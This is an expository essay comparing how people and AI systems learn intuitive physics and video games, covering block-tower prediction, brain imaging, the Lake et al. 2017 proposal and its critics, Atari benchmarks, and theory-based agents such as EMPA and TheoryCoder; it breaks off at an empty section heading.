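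Lerer, Gross and Fergus tried this at Facebook in *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example* (2016). They used a game engine to build 180,000 virtual towers of two, three or four coloured blocks, about half of them unstable, and recorded what happened to each. They set aside 12,288 for testing and trained convolutional networks on the rest. The networks predicted from a single picture whether a tower would fall, and some also predicted where each block would be up to four seconds later.

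The best of these networks, PhysNet, judged 89% of new virtual towers correctly, better than any of the ten people who took the same test. On the researchers' photographs of 493 stacks of real wooden blocks, its accuracy fell to 67%, similar to people's. Another network, GoogLeNet, scored 86.5% on virtual towers with or without earlier training on ordinary photographs, but on real blocks it scored 69% with that training and 59% without it.

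To test whether the networks had memorised arrangements, Lerer and colleagues left one height out of the training. PhysNet got 77% of four-block towers right after seeing only towers of two and three blocks, compared with 85% when its training had included all three heights. For three-block towers, the corresponding figures were 84.5% and 88%. When the researchers covered parts of a picture, the prediction changed most if they hid an unstable joint or a block steadying the tower. So the network had learned something about which joints matter, and could apply it to a tower with one more block than it had seen in training.

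That is a much smaller step than the one people took from judging towers to predicting what happens when a table is bumped. Lerer and colleagues acknowledge that their networks need many thousands of examples and do poorly on cases far from their training data, because they have to learn physics from scratch. Battaglia and colleagues' model needed no training towers only because its designers had written the physics into it. The networks' knowledge also came indirectly from a physics engine, which had produced all their training examples.

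PhysNet's confidence in its predictions for real towers correlated with people's at 0.69, while people's judgments correlated with what the towers actually did at 0.60. For virtual towers, these correlations were 0.45 and 0.41. A model can therefore correlate highly with human judgments without simulating. However, Pramod, Cohen and colleagues (2022) report in *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain* that a direct comparison in 2016 found that simulations matched people's errors better than convolutional networks did.

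Pramod and colleagues also tested how far such networks generalise. They trained a simple classifier to tell stable scenes from unstable ones using the output of a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. The classifier correctly judged 60% of block towers, 75% of scenes with everyday objects and 71% of scenes with people, such as someone about to lose their balance. When the researchers trained the classifier on one kind of scene and tested it on another, it did little better than chance. But the underlying network had not been trained to predict motion, so we cannot infer from this result what networks trained to predict video can learn.

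### Physical prediction in the brain

If people have a physics engine, some part of the brain has to run it. In 2016 Jason Fischer, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues scanned people as they watched films of block towers. They had to say either where the tower would fall or whether it had more blue or yellow blocks. Regions towards the top of the brain, in the frontal and parietal lobes, were more active when people judged where the tower would fall, although the films were the same. Researchers now call these regions the physics network.

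Researchers later used scans to look for the quantities a simulation would need. Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher (2019), in *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain*, could tell from activity in these regions how heavy an object in a video was, even when the type of event or the object's material changed. Pramod and colleagues found a pattern of activity for instability that was similar for toppling objects and for people losing their balance, but did not extend to people in danger from an animal. The visual regions that recognise objects had no such general pattern. The physics network also responded more strongly to unstable scenes, as expected if there is more to simulate when something is about to move. Paulun, Pramod and colleagues (2025) found that the network represents liquids and granular materials as well as solid objects.

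These regions may not be specialised for physics. They lie near, and partly overlap, the "multiple demand" network, which is active during many kinds of difficult tasks. Pramod, Hutchinson and Kanwisher (2025), in *Intuitive physical and domain-general reasoning are dissociable in the human brain*, scanned 20 people and concluded that the two networks can be told apart. But Maione and Liu (2026), in *Distinct and shared neural resources between processing of dynamic physical objects and spatial working memory*, found that the regions most active when 28 adults tracked physical objects also responded when the same adults had to remember locations. Some overlap is expected, since any simulation involves keeping track of where things are, but it means that activity in these regions is not enough to show that someone is reasoning about physics.

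The most detailed evidence comes from Bougou, Pramod and colleagues (2026), who recorded from electrodes implanted in the parietal lobes of two paralysed men for *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex*. In one man, they could measure individual cells and small clusters of cells, and more of these responded when he judged where a tower would fall than when he compared its colours. He then watched videos in which a cylinder rolled towards a bowl, or a cube flew towards a mug, and either hit it or missed. A program trained to tell hits from misses using his brain activity during one kind of video also worked on the other kind, from 300 to 400 milliseconds before contact. Of 262 recordings from cells or clusters, 49 showed a preference for physics, a response before contact and a response when he tried to move his hand.

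This is good evidence that the brain predicts collisions in a form that applies to different objects and movements. But the recordings come from a patch of one man's brain four millimetres across, and recordings alone cannot show that he needed those cells to make the prediction. They also don't show that his brain simulated anything. It could have learned to predict a "hit" from the direction of a rolling cylinder, without representing the positions in between. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* (2025) identifies the central issue as whether the brain repeatedly updates where objects are over short intervals, as a physics engine does. Bougou and colleagues leave that question open for human parietal cortex.

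## The 2017 proposal of Lake and colleagues, and the replies to it

Tenenbaum, who helped develop the mental simulation account, also worked with Lake and two others on a proposal that used findings about infants and adults to advise engineers. They circulated it in 2016 and published it in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2017, with 27 commentaries. By then neural networks could match people at recognising objects and at many video games, and a program that combined them with search had beaten a world-class Go player. Lake and colleagues admired these systems but doubted that they learned as people do.

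Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn new concepts and tasks from little data, and can use what they learn for many purposes.
2. They can do this because they have intuitive physics, intuitive psychology, causal models, compositionality and learning-to-learn.
3. The neural networks of 2016 lacked most of these ingredients, so they needed far more data and coped badly with change.
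4. Machines that are to learn and think like people therefore need these ingredients.

Compositionality means building new ideas out of familiar parts. Someone who sees an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle can understand it as wheels, a platform and handlebars. Learning-to-learn means that earlier tasks make later ones quicker to master. Intuitive physics and psychology are the start-up software, and a learner extends it through the other ingredients.

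Lake and colleagues had tested part of their proposal on handwriting. Their program, Bayesian Program Learning, represents a character as instructions for drawing it, made up of pen strokes and the relations between them. After training on about 150 characters from five alphabets, it could recognise a new character from one example as well as people can. Convolutional networks with the same training made errors 23% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Causal, compositional structure therefore helped a great deal in a domain where the designers already knew how people produce characters.

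The second step of the argument does not fully support the fourth, because a machine might match people by other means. Lake and colleagues quote a textbook remark that engineers achieved flight when they stopped imitating birds. They answer that people are still the best example of intelligence we have, so it makes sense to study how human intelligence works.

Lake and colleagues take no position on whether the ingredients are innate, and they do not insist that engineers build them in. They say that people might learn some of the structure that the researchers wrote into their handwriting program, and that a human-like machine should eventually learn it too.

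### 924 hours of Frostbite

Their best-known example is Frostbite, a 1983 game for the Atari console. The player guides a figure across moving ice floes. Jumping onto a white floe turns it blue and adds a piece to an igloo, which the figure must reach before time runs out. Fish earn extra points, while bears, geese and cold water are deadly.

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind had trained a network called DQN (deep Q-network) on 49 Atari games by deep reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. Its only inputs were the screen and the score. DQN reached human level or better on 29 games but did badly at Frostbite, where a player has to plan several jumps ahead. It trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 924 hours at 60 frames a second, and replayed each frame about eight more times. The professional gamer it was compared with had practised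 each game for about two hours.

The table gives scores as a percentage of the professional's average of 4,335 points.

| Player | Experience of Frostbite | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | None | 1.5% |
| Original DQN | 924 hours | Under 10% |
| DQN with better replay | 2 hours | Under 3.5% |
| DQN with better replay | 116 hours | 19% |
| DQN with better replay | 231 hours | 46% |
| DQN with better replay | Full training | 83% |
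| DQN with better replay and design | Full training | 96% |
| Tomer Ullman | About 5 minutes | 81% |
| Tomer Ullman | 15 minutes | 180% |
| Joshua Tenenbaum | About 5 minutes | 94% |
| Joshua Tenenbaum | Up to 20 minutes | 155% |

Ullman and Tenenbaum, two of the authors, each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then tried the game themselves. The test was informal. Each of their figures comes from a single session, while the professional's is an average over 30, and Ullman's score barely changed between five and ten minutes, then more than doubled by 15. But luck can't plausibly explain the gap between minutes of play and hundreds of hours. A bigger problem is that Lake and colleagues picked a game that gave DQN particular trouble. Tenenbaum and others later made a more careful comparison between people and a program called EMPA.

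### The same game with a different goal

Lake and colleagues then imagine giving a Frostbite player a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, catching as many fish as possible, touching every floe exactly once, or beating a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them. They think a competent player could switch to any of these goals with little or no further practice, while DQN would need substantial retraining.

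For each situation s and action a, DQN learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total expected score if it takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards. For example, it might estimate 300 points for a jump to the left and 120 for a jump to the right. These numbers don't show whether the points will come from floes or from fish, so they don't help a player who now wants only fish.

A model-based learner stores how the game responds to each action separately from how much each outcome is worth. If the goal changes, the learner can keep its model of the game, replace the values and plan again. People do lose some of this flexibility when a skill becomes a habit. The argument shows why a world model is useful, but not that the model must represent objects. Lake and colleagues report no experiment with the new goals. They call it a conjecture that people would switch easily, although anyone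 who has played a video game will probably find it believable.

### Players with years of experience

A reviewer of an early draft objected that people and DQN were not really doing the same task, because a person comes to Frostbite after years of solving related problems, while DQN starts from scratch. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said the objection restated their own point, since people never start from scratch and the aim was to build machines that also begin with prior knowledge.

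The reply is reasonable, but if we accept it, the 924 hours mainly reflect the different starting points of people and DQN, and are little evidence of which learns better from a given start. In 2016 researchers gave a network some experience before it tried a new game. The network, called Actor-Mimic, learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks, with about 18.5 hours of each. This training could cut the number of frames it needed to reach a given score on a new game from four or five million to one or two million. But a million frames is more than four and a half hours of play, and Lake and colleagues found, again informally, that people needed only a few minutes.

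Lake and colleagues doubted that more practice alone would close the gap. Evolution produced brains with the right ingredients by trying out many different structures over millions of years. A network with fixed wiring that learns by making small adjustments to its connections might never find equivalent representations, even with unlimited data. They said they were unsure and that the idea deserved a proper test. This doubt matters more to engineers than anything else in the article, because if it is wrong, the ingredients could be essential and networks could still learn them without anyone building them in.

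### Letting machines build their own models

Nineteen researchers at DeepMind were more hopeful about learning. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) accepted the list of ingredients and agreed that human-like intelligence depends on rich internal models, but they wanted machines to learn these models with as little hand-design as possible. One of the researchers, Peter Battaglia, had led the work on block towers.

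They pointed out that knowledge of physics and psychology is unusually easy to build in, because scientists have studied both for a long time. Nobody has a comparable theory of conversation, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. Even playing Frostbite draws on knowledge of igloos, polar bears, cold water and the conventions of video games, and engineers could never finish writing down all the knowledge of this kind.

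Their other main argument concerned pretraining. Lake and colleagues had complained that a rival network, which could draw new versions of a character after seeing it once, needed a great deal of pretraining. Botvinick and colleagues asked why knowledge that a programmer installs should be better than knowledge that a network acquires. The programmer who decided to represent letters as pen strokes had years of experience with letters, so the handwriting program depended on the programmer's own pretraining. The network also worked on pictures of faces, where pen strokes would have been no use.

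This is a good point about fairness, but it does not make the two methods equal. A designer's knowledge and a trained network are both easy to copy once they exist, so the practical differences are how much data and labour each takes to produce and how many other tasks each helps with. Lake and colleagues can point out that their program needed only five alphabets, while convolutional networks still made two to three times as many errors as people after training on 30. Botvinick and colleagues can argue that their method can also be used for faces.

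Botvinick and colleagues were willing to build in very general assumptions, such as that a thing looks the same wherever it appears in a picture, or that a scene consists of objects and relations. Networks built on the assumption of objects and relations had learned how physical systems move and then made predictions for numbers of objects they had not been trained on, which was one of the challenges Lake and colleagues had set. The two groups therefore disagreed more about whether to build in detailed knowledge of objects than about whether to build in the idea of an object.

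Some critics objected to the ingredients themselves. Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues, including James McClelland (a pioneer of neural networks in psychology), argued in *Building on prior knowledge without building it in* that a commitment to compositional representations has many drawbacks. This disagreement is more basic because, if they are right, a machine could have plenty of prior knowledge without storing it as recombinable parts.

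### The case for building in more

The psychologist Gary Marcus thought that the field had swung too far towards learning, and that even its most celebrated successes relied on built-in structure. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, summed up the choice as

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and hardly any a.

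DeepMind had described its program AlphaGo Zero as mastering Go "without human knowledge". Marcus listed what its designers had supplied. They gave it the rules and the layout of the board, a procedure for searching through possible moves and countermoves, and convolutional layers that recognise a pattern of stones wherever it occurs. They also built in the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value. The designers knew that this isn't true of chess, so they took that part out when they adapted the program to play it.

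Marcus is right that the program was not a blank slate. But most of what its designers built in has little to do with core knowledge. Infants presumably aren't born with a search procedure for board games, and Marcus remarks that the program's built-in structure was more specific to Go than anything a person could plausibly have innately. The example supports building in structure that suits the task, which is different from giving machines an infant's concepts. Marcus admits that the positive case is weaker than the negative one, because nobody had systematically tested which kinds of innate knowledge help across many problems.

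Marcus proposed ten candidates for what must be innate for general intelligence, including representations of objects, causality, places and paths, and what objects can be used for. He later thought the list should have included time and perhaps other people's intentions. Marcus reports that the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun replied, in a public debate in 2017, that none of the ten needed to be innate. Marcus noted that LeCun's early work on convolution had argued for building knowledge into networks to help them generalise.

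Marcus took many of the candidates from the research of Spelke, who has mostly written about children. In the summary of *What Babies Know*, Spelke argues that children learn fast and flexibly because they are endowed with at least six core systems, and in the reply to commentators adds that no learning is possible without cognitive systems to support it. Spelke also says that machines need far more data than children to acquire common sense, and attributes the difference to core knowledge and language. This claim about children doesn't settle what a machine with more data needs.

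In an email that Marcus quotes, Spelke gives another reason to keep the list of core systems short, which is that an infant with more systems needs more information to work out which one applies to a given situation. A machine with many built-in modules could face the same problem.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, thinks the list should be shorter still. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he describes a pattern that recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps for a while, but then progress slows and a simpler method that can use much more computing power eventually overtakes it.

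Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning then did better with even less of that knowledge. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering structure, chiefly search and learning. He says we should stop trying to find simple ways to think about things such as space, objects and other agents, because the outside world is endlessly complicated.

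Sutton's argument almost directly rejects start-up software, although he does not mention Lake and colleagues. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that engineers had moved human knowledge into the design of networks, the choice of training data and the labels on pictures, rather than eliminating it. Convolution, which Sutton accepts, is a human idea about how objects appear in images, and a network that had to learn it from examples would need far more computation. Brooks also wanted to count all the resources used in learning everything, including electricity. A self-driving car of the time used about 2,500 watts for its computing, while a human brain uses about 20.

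Brooks is right that people still make important choices, but this doesn't quite answer Sutton. Convolution assumes much less about the world than a physics engine does, and the historical trend Sutton describes is towards weaker assumptions. A better reason for caution is that Sutton's examples come from areas where experience is plentiful. A computer can play as many games of chess or Go against itself as its computing power allows, and there are many recordings of speech. The lesson applies less to a learner that has only two hours with a new game, because extra computing power doesn't provide more hours.

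### Two hours of Atari

Researchers have since tested that case with a benchmark called Atari 100k, in which an agent learns each of 26 games from 100,000 actions. Each action lasts four frames, so this is a little under two hours of play per game, about as long as the professional practiced. Researchers usually scale the scores so that random play is 0% and the professional's score is 100%.

EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced in 2021, averaged 194%. Its median was 109%, so it beat the professional on about half the games. It builds on DeepMind's MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to search ahead. MuZero had already mastered Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which were on Marcus's list of hidden assumptions, but it still used search. In 2023 Max Schwarzer and colleagues reached about human level with an agent called BBF ("bigger, better,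 faster"), which does no planning. They used a larger network, trained it many times on the same experience and periodically reset parts of it. In 2024 EfficientZero V2 raised the average to about 243% and the median to 129%.

None of these agents has a built-in concept of an object. Their success shows that much of DQN's need for data came from its particular method, not from its lack of start-up software. BBF also supports Sutton's case more than one might expect, because its designers used extra computation to partly make up for the agent's limited experience.

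Progress on Frostbite itself was slower than the averages suggest. EfficientZero scored only about 300 points, or 7% of the professional's score, and BBF scored about 2,400, or 55%. The testing rules differ slightly from those behind the earlier table. BBF did far better after two hours of play than the original DQN did after 924 hours, but worse than Ullman and Tenenbaum did after five minutes.

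The benchmark also does not test the changed goals. Each agent learns every game from scratch and always plays for the ordinary score. EfficientZero's world model learns mainly to predict what matters for that score, so it might well omit what a player would need for a different goal. Newer tests, such as ARC-AGI-3, instead measure how quickly a system can make sense of a game it has never seen.

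### Lake's reassessment in 2025

The Atari agents learned each game from scratch. Large language models take the other route that Lake and colleagues had considered, an enormous amount of training before the task begins. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) examines what this has achieved. The paper is mainly about symbols, the discrete elements that logic, grammar and computer programs combine by rules. Many cognitive scientists had thought a mind needs symbols to combine ideas freely and learn from a few examples. Lake's handwriting program belongs to that tradition.

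Griffiths and colleagues now think neural networks undermine this argument. Language models can combine ideas that probably never occurred together in their training data, for example by writing a proof about prime numbers in the style of Shakespeare. They can also pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. Earlier networks did both poorly, and better design alone had not fixed this.

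Much of the improvement seems to come from meta-learning, a form of learning to learn. In ordinary training, a network fits one set of examples and is then tested. In meta-learning, it trains on a long series of small problems, each with its own examples and test, and is rewarded for generalising correctly from the examples to the test. For instance, each problem might contain a few pictures from a new category, and the network has to pick out others that belong to it. If the right answer always depends on shape, the network acquires a bias towards shape, but the same network would acquire a bias towards colour if the answer always depended on colour. The second program in the grid example learned its assumption this way, by training on thousands of other grids.

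Griffiths and colleagues conclude that a pretrained network can have entirely different inductive biases from one trained from scratch, including biases that researchers had thought required explicit symbols. This is a concession for Lake, who with his colleagues doubted in 2016 that small adjustments to a fixed network could ever produce the right representations. Here such adjustments produced some of them. The conclusion also supports Botvinick and colleagues, who had named learning-to-learn as a way to install prior knowledge without writing it by hand.

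But the concession is consistent with the main argument of 2016, which did not depend on building the ingredients in. Griffiths and colleagues still hold that fast learning depends on strong inductive biases, and that babies have biases towards tracking objects and inferring causes. They also think that symbols remain useful for describing the problems a mind has to solve, even if the brain solves them by other means. For example, a network might follow the rules of grammar very closely without containing a list of them.

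They also still object that the models need too much data. People learn a language from perhaps 10 to 100 million words, while language models train on trillions. Models trained on only as many words as a person gets have much weaker language skills, and networks trained on video from children's head cameras do not yet show strong symbolic abilities. This matters more for a theory of how children learn than for an engineer who can pay for the training once and then use the network on thousands of tasks.

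The successful networks also had help, because they trained on language, mathematics and computer code that people produced using the abilities in question, much as PhysNet learned about falling blocks from a physics engine. Griffiths and colleagues do not know whether a network could acquire the same biases from an ordinary child's experience. Their evidence is also mostly about language and rules, so it does not show whether pretraining gives a network an equally dependable grasp of solid objects and what happens when they collide.

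## People and the EMPA program learning the same video games

The Frostbite comparison showed that adults bring useful knowledge to a new game, but not which parts of that knowledge they rely on. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues changed a single game in ways that made different parts of that knowledge useless, and measured how much longer people took to finish it.

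### One game in ten versions

In the original game, a small figure has to fetch a key and take it to a door, using platforms and ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. If the figure dies, the game starts again. The researchers told players to use the arrow keys but did not tell them the goal. They recruited a different group of 120 people online for each version. Every version had the same layout and the same shortest route to the door.

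| What the researchers changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of pictures | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
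| Ladders that need alternate left and right presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Meaning, objects, uses and similarity all hidden | 20 | 40 |
| Whole game turned so that things fall sideways | About 3 | More than 3.3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | About 3 | More than 3.3 |

The pictures helped people guess the goal. Nearly everyone who played the original version reached the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 people who saw plain blocks did.

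Hiding the objects among decoys slowed players more than any other single change. A plain block gives no clue to what it does, but it stands out, so people try it. When every stretch of platform has a coloured block, they no longer know where to go next. Making every platform and ladder look different slowed players almost as much, because someone who had worked out how to climb one ladder could not recognise the next.

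In the version that combined these changes, people moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. The 20-minute average may be too low if the people who quit were having the most trouble.

To check whether the changes had simply made the screen harder to read, Dubey and colleagues gave similar versions of a smaller game to a deep reinforcement learning agent designed to be curious. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for the agent. The agent needed about four million actions to finish the smaller game, while people needed about 3,000. It did no worse when the researchers hid the meaning of things, added decoys or textured the empty space. It took nearly twice as long when similar things stopped looking alike, probably because its convolutional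 network had an assumption of similarity built in. However, these averages include only successful runs, so they would not reveal a change that made the agent fail more often.

This is good evidence that adults use general assumptions about objects to learn a game, but less direct evidence for core knowledge as Spelke describes it. No version of the game made objects pass through one another or stop existing when hidden, and the idea that distinct things are worth investigating is not one of Spelke's principles. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants acquire the most important assumptions first, starting with objects, then similarity, and much later what particular things are and what one can do with them. But the ranking by importance is loose, because people lost about as much time without objects as without similarity.

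Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. They missed the rewards the researchers had hidden in the empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A language for describing games

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis, Loula and colleagues tried to give a program the knowledge that Dubey and colleagues had taken away from people. They called the program EMPA, short for Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent, and the general approach theory-based reinforcement learning. An agent of this kind learns a theory, which is an explicit causal model of the objects and agents around it, and uses it to decide what to do.

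EMPA expresses its theories in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which Tom Schaul designed for simple Atari-style games. A description in this language has three parts:

- Object types, which specify how each kind of object moves. It may stay still, wander at random, fly in a straight line, or chase or avoid something.
- Interaction rules, which specify what happens when an object of one type touches an object of another. For example, one may push, destroy or pick up the other. EMPA considers 14 kinds of effect, and a rule can have a condition, such as that the player holds a key.
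- Win and loss conditions. EMPA considers only conditions in which the number of objects of some type reaches zero.

Much of this is a simplified form of core knowledge. Objects affect each other only by contact, and some of them have goals. The language also includes the assumption that objects of the same type always behave the same way.

EMPA has to work out the description from what it observes. It scores each possible description θ using Bayes' rule:

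p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) × p(θ)

Here s is the sequence of game states so far and a is the sequence of actions. The term p(s | θ, a) measures how well the description θ predicts what happened, and p(θ) is the prior. EMPA's prior is uniform, so it treats all descriptions in its language as equally probable at the start. Its built-in knowledge therefore consists mostly of the language's restrictions, which exclude many conceivable games.

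A game with only ten types of object has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions. EMPA can handle this many because it scores the movements, contacts and endings separately, without listing complete descriptions.

### Five events in an invented game

Suppose the player is a white square in a game with two red squares, one green and one yellow. To keep the numbers small, suppose that when the player touches a coloured square, there are only five possible effects: it blocks the player, moves, disappears, kills the player or teleports the player. The player wins by clearing all the squares of one colour. With five possible effects for each of three colours, and three possible ways to win, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 375 descriptions. (This leaves out what the coloured squares do to one another.)

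1. The player touches a red square, which disappears. Only one of the five possible effects of red fits, so 75 descriptions remain.
2. The player touches the green square and dies. The level restarts, and 15 descriptions remain.
3. The player touches the yellow square, which moves. The three remaining descriptions differ only in how to win.
4. The player clears both red squares, but the game continues. Two descriptions remain.
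5. The player has not yet seen what happens when yellow touches green, so it pushes the yellow square into the green one. The green square disappears and the player wins. One description remains.

The first collision alone rules out 300 of the 375 descriptions. The player can also use it to predict what will happen with the other red square and with every red square on later levels.

EMPA is a little less strict than this. It gives the events in a contact a probability of 1 − ε if a description explains all of them, and ε otherwise, where ε is a small number. If ε were 0.01, a single contact would multiply the odds of a rule that explained it over one that did not by 99. When an established rule fails, EMPA adds the simplest condition that would account for the exception, such as requiring the player to have a key to open a door.

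### Choosing what to touch

In the fifth step, the player pushed one square into another just to see what would happen. EMPA likewise sets out to produce every contact between types of object that it has not yet observed, because one contact usually reveals the rule for that pair. It also tries to clear away all the objects of any type it can remove, in case that wins the game.

If the player picks something up, EMPA restarts its list of contacts, because carrying the object might change what other things do. In Zelda, one of the games in the experiment, EMPA finds a key and then tests everything again. The key's only effect is that touching the door now wins the level, but it could have let EMPA walk through walls instead.

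To reach its goals, EMPA uses its most probable description as a simulator and tries out sequences of actions before it moves. It gives each imagined state s a value:

V(s) = goal reward + subgoal reward + gradient reward

If the goal is to collect all the diamonds on the screen, the goal reward is for collecting the last one, the subgoal reward is for each diamond collected along the way, and the gradient reward is for getting closer to the nearest one. EMPA also saves time by discarding simulated states that contain nothing new. It plans again if the player or a nearby dangerous object is not where it predicted.

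### The 90-game comparison

Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA and 300 people on 90 games, consisting of 27 basic games and their variants. Each game had four to six levels, and 20 people played it. All the objects were plain coloured squares, so players could not tell what an object did from its appearance. The researchers also tested DDQN, an improved version of DQN, and Rainbow, which combines several such improvements. These agents could take up to a million actions per game.

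The researchers measured learning efficiency as

κ = (levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ actions taken)

For example, someone who completes all five levels of a game in 500 actions scores 1 × 5/500, or 0.01. An agent that completes two of the five levels in 250,000 actions scores 0.4 × 2/250,000, about 3,000 times lower.

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people on about two-thirds of them. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow did no better on average. People and EMPA usually touched deadly objects only a few times, while DDQN typically touched them hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them.

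A factor of ten is a generous standard for "human-level", and EMPA had some clear failures. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes into holes, fewer than three of its ten runs completed a level. EMPA also had one advantage over people, because its games waited for it to move and it could spend up to 24 hours on each, while people's games continued whether or not they pressed a key.

The deep reinforcement learning agents, DDQN and Rainbow, had little chance of keeping up with people, who usually finished a game within 1,000 actions, when these agents were still exploring at random. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge this and say they included the agents only to show how large the gains from more human-like learning might be.

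The researchers then removed parts of EMPA. When they replaced its exploration with random actions, it failed badly at games where the player has to do several things in the right order before getting any reward. Without its subgoals, gradient rewards or method for discarding states, it could not complete a single level of some games. These weakened versions failed about as often as DDQN, although they still had an object-based causal model. To learn fast, an agent with such a model must therefore also be able to choose what to try and search efficiently for a plan.

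Tsividis and colleagues did not test a version of EMPA that kept the exploration and planning but replaced the object-based model. Such a version would be hard to build, because EMPA's exploration and planning goals are defined in terms of objects. But without that test, we can't say how much of EMPA's learning speed comes from the model.

### What EMPA starts with

The main objection to EMPA is that it starts with much more than an infant's knowledge. It receives a list of objects with their types and positions, so it never has to find them in a picture. Its designers also told it which object the player controls and which objects are walls. All 90 games were written in the same language that EMPA uses for its theories, so it could almost always consider the correct description. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether it would work as well in environments that fit its assumptions less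 closely.

EMPA is given its objects and the language for its theories. This matters less if EMPA is a theory of how adults learn, because adults see coloured squares as objects without effort, and many have played similar games. They may even start with more knowledge than EMPA does. Pouncy (2022), in *Theory-based reinforcement learning*, found evidence that people learning a game favour some theories over others because of the theories' structure and content, and that agents with the same preferences learn more like people do. EMPA's uniform prior contains no such preferences. For an engineer, however, finding the objects and choosing a suitable language may be the hardest parts of the problem.

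### Theories in the brain

If people learn theories as EMPA does, their brains should show signs of holding a theory and revising it when it fails. In *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023) looked for these signs in brain scans of 32 people learning to play games of this kind. Each person played six games, with nine levels per game and one minute per level.

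Tomov and colleagues found activity that matched EMPA's theories in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They also found signs of theory updating there and in two regions involved in vision, the occipital cortex and the fusiform gyrus. When people updated a theory, its representation briefly became stronger, and information seemed to flow from the front of the brain to the back. Tomov and colleagues suggest that the theory shapes predictions in the visual regions, and that errors in these predictions lead people to revise the theory.

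*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same recordings to test language models. The researchers gave each model a text description of what a player was seeing and used the model's internal activity to predict the player's brain activity. These predictions were roughly ten times better than those from EMPA's theories or the deep reinforcement learning agents, but the best correlations were only about 0.07 to 0.10.

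This does not show that people learn games the way language models do. The test used only EMPA's theories and left out its exploration and planning. The language models also predicted nearly as well when the researchers removed 90% of the game's history from the text, and about as well with fewer hints about how such games work. The models therefore seem to capture how people represent the current scene, and that representation could account for much more brain activity than the theory of the rules does.

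### Theories written in Python

EMPA's language, VGDL, can describe only a narrow range of games, and EMPA's planning is slow. In *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) replaced VGDL with Python, an ordinary programming language that can express almost any rule. There are too many possible Python programs to search one by one, so their agent, TheoryCoder, uses a language model, GPT-4o, to write one. TheoryCoder first takes up to ten random actions, and GPT-4o then writes a program to predict what each action will do. When a prediction is wrong, TheoryCoder gives GPT-4o the predicted and actual outcomes and prompts it to correct the program.

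In the puzzle game Baba Is You, for example, the player changes the rules by pushing words together. Forming the phrase "rock is flag" turns every rock into a flag. TheoryCoder's program did not predict this at first, but the language model added the rule after flags replaced the rocks. Such a rule would be hard to express in VGDL, because VGDL describes what happens when objects collide.

TheoryCoder completed every level it tried of Sokoban and Push Boulders, two games that EMPA had played badly. It needed only one program for each game and never had to correct either one. When OpenAI's o1 model planned the moves directly, it completed one of five Sokoban levels and one of four Push Boulders levels. TheoryCoder's program for Baba Is You also worked without changes on all 40 levels of another version of the game.

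Ahmed and colleagues had to write TheoryCoder's more abstract concepts by hand. In Sokoban, they supplied the idea of pushing one box into a hole without getting any others stuck. This let the agent plan for one box at a time, which cut planning time on one level from about 150 seconds to 0.4.

TheoryCoder-2, which Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, also gets these concepts from the language model. On easy levels of a game called BabyAI, it learned the actions "pick up" and "unlock", which it then combined on harder levels. It used about 2,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) on one of those harder levels, compared with about 45,000 when it had to learn the concepts from scratch. It solved two of the three hardest levels, and none of the agents it was compared with solved both.

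TheoryCoder-2 still needs a list of objects in text, and its success can depend on how the researchers write that list. At first, they listed open doors and closed doors as different kinds of object, and the agent wrote code that wrongly treated an open door as missing from the list. It stopped making such mistakes when they listed a door as one object that could be open or closed. With this change, they in effect told the agent that a door is still the same door after someone opens it.

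### Hundreds of small programs

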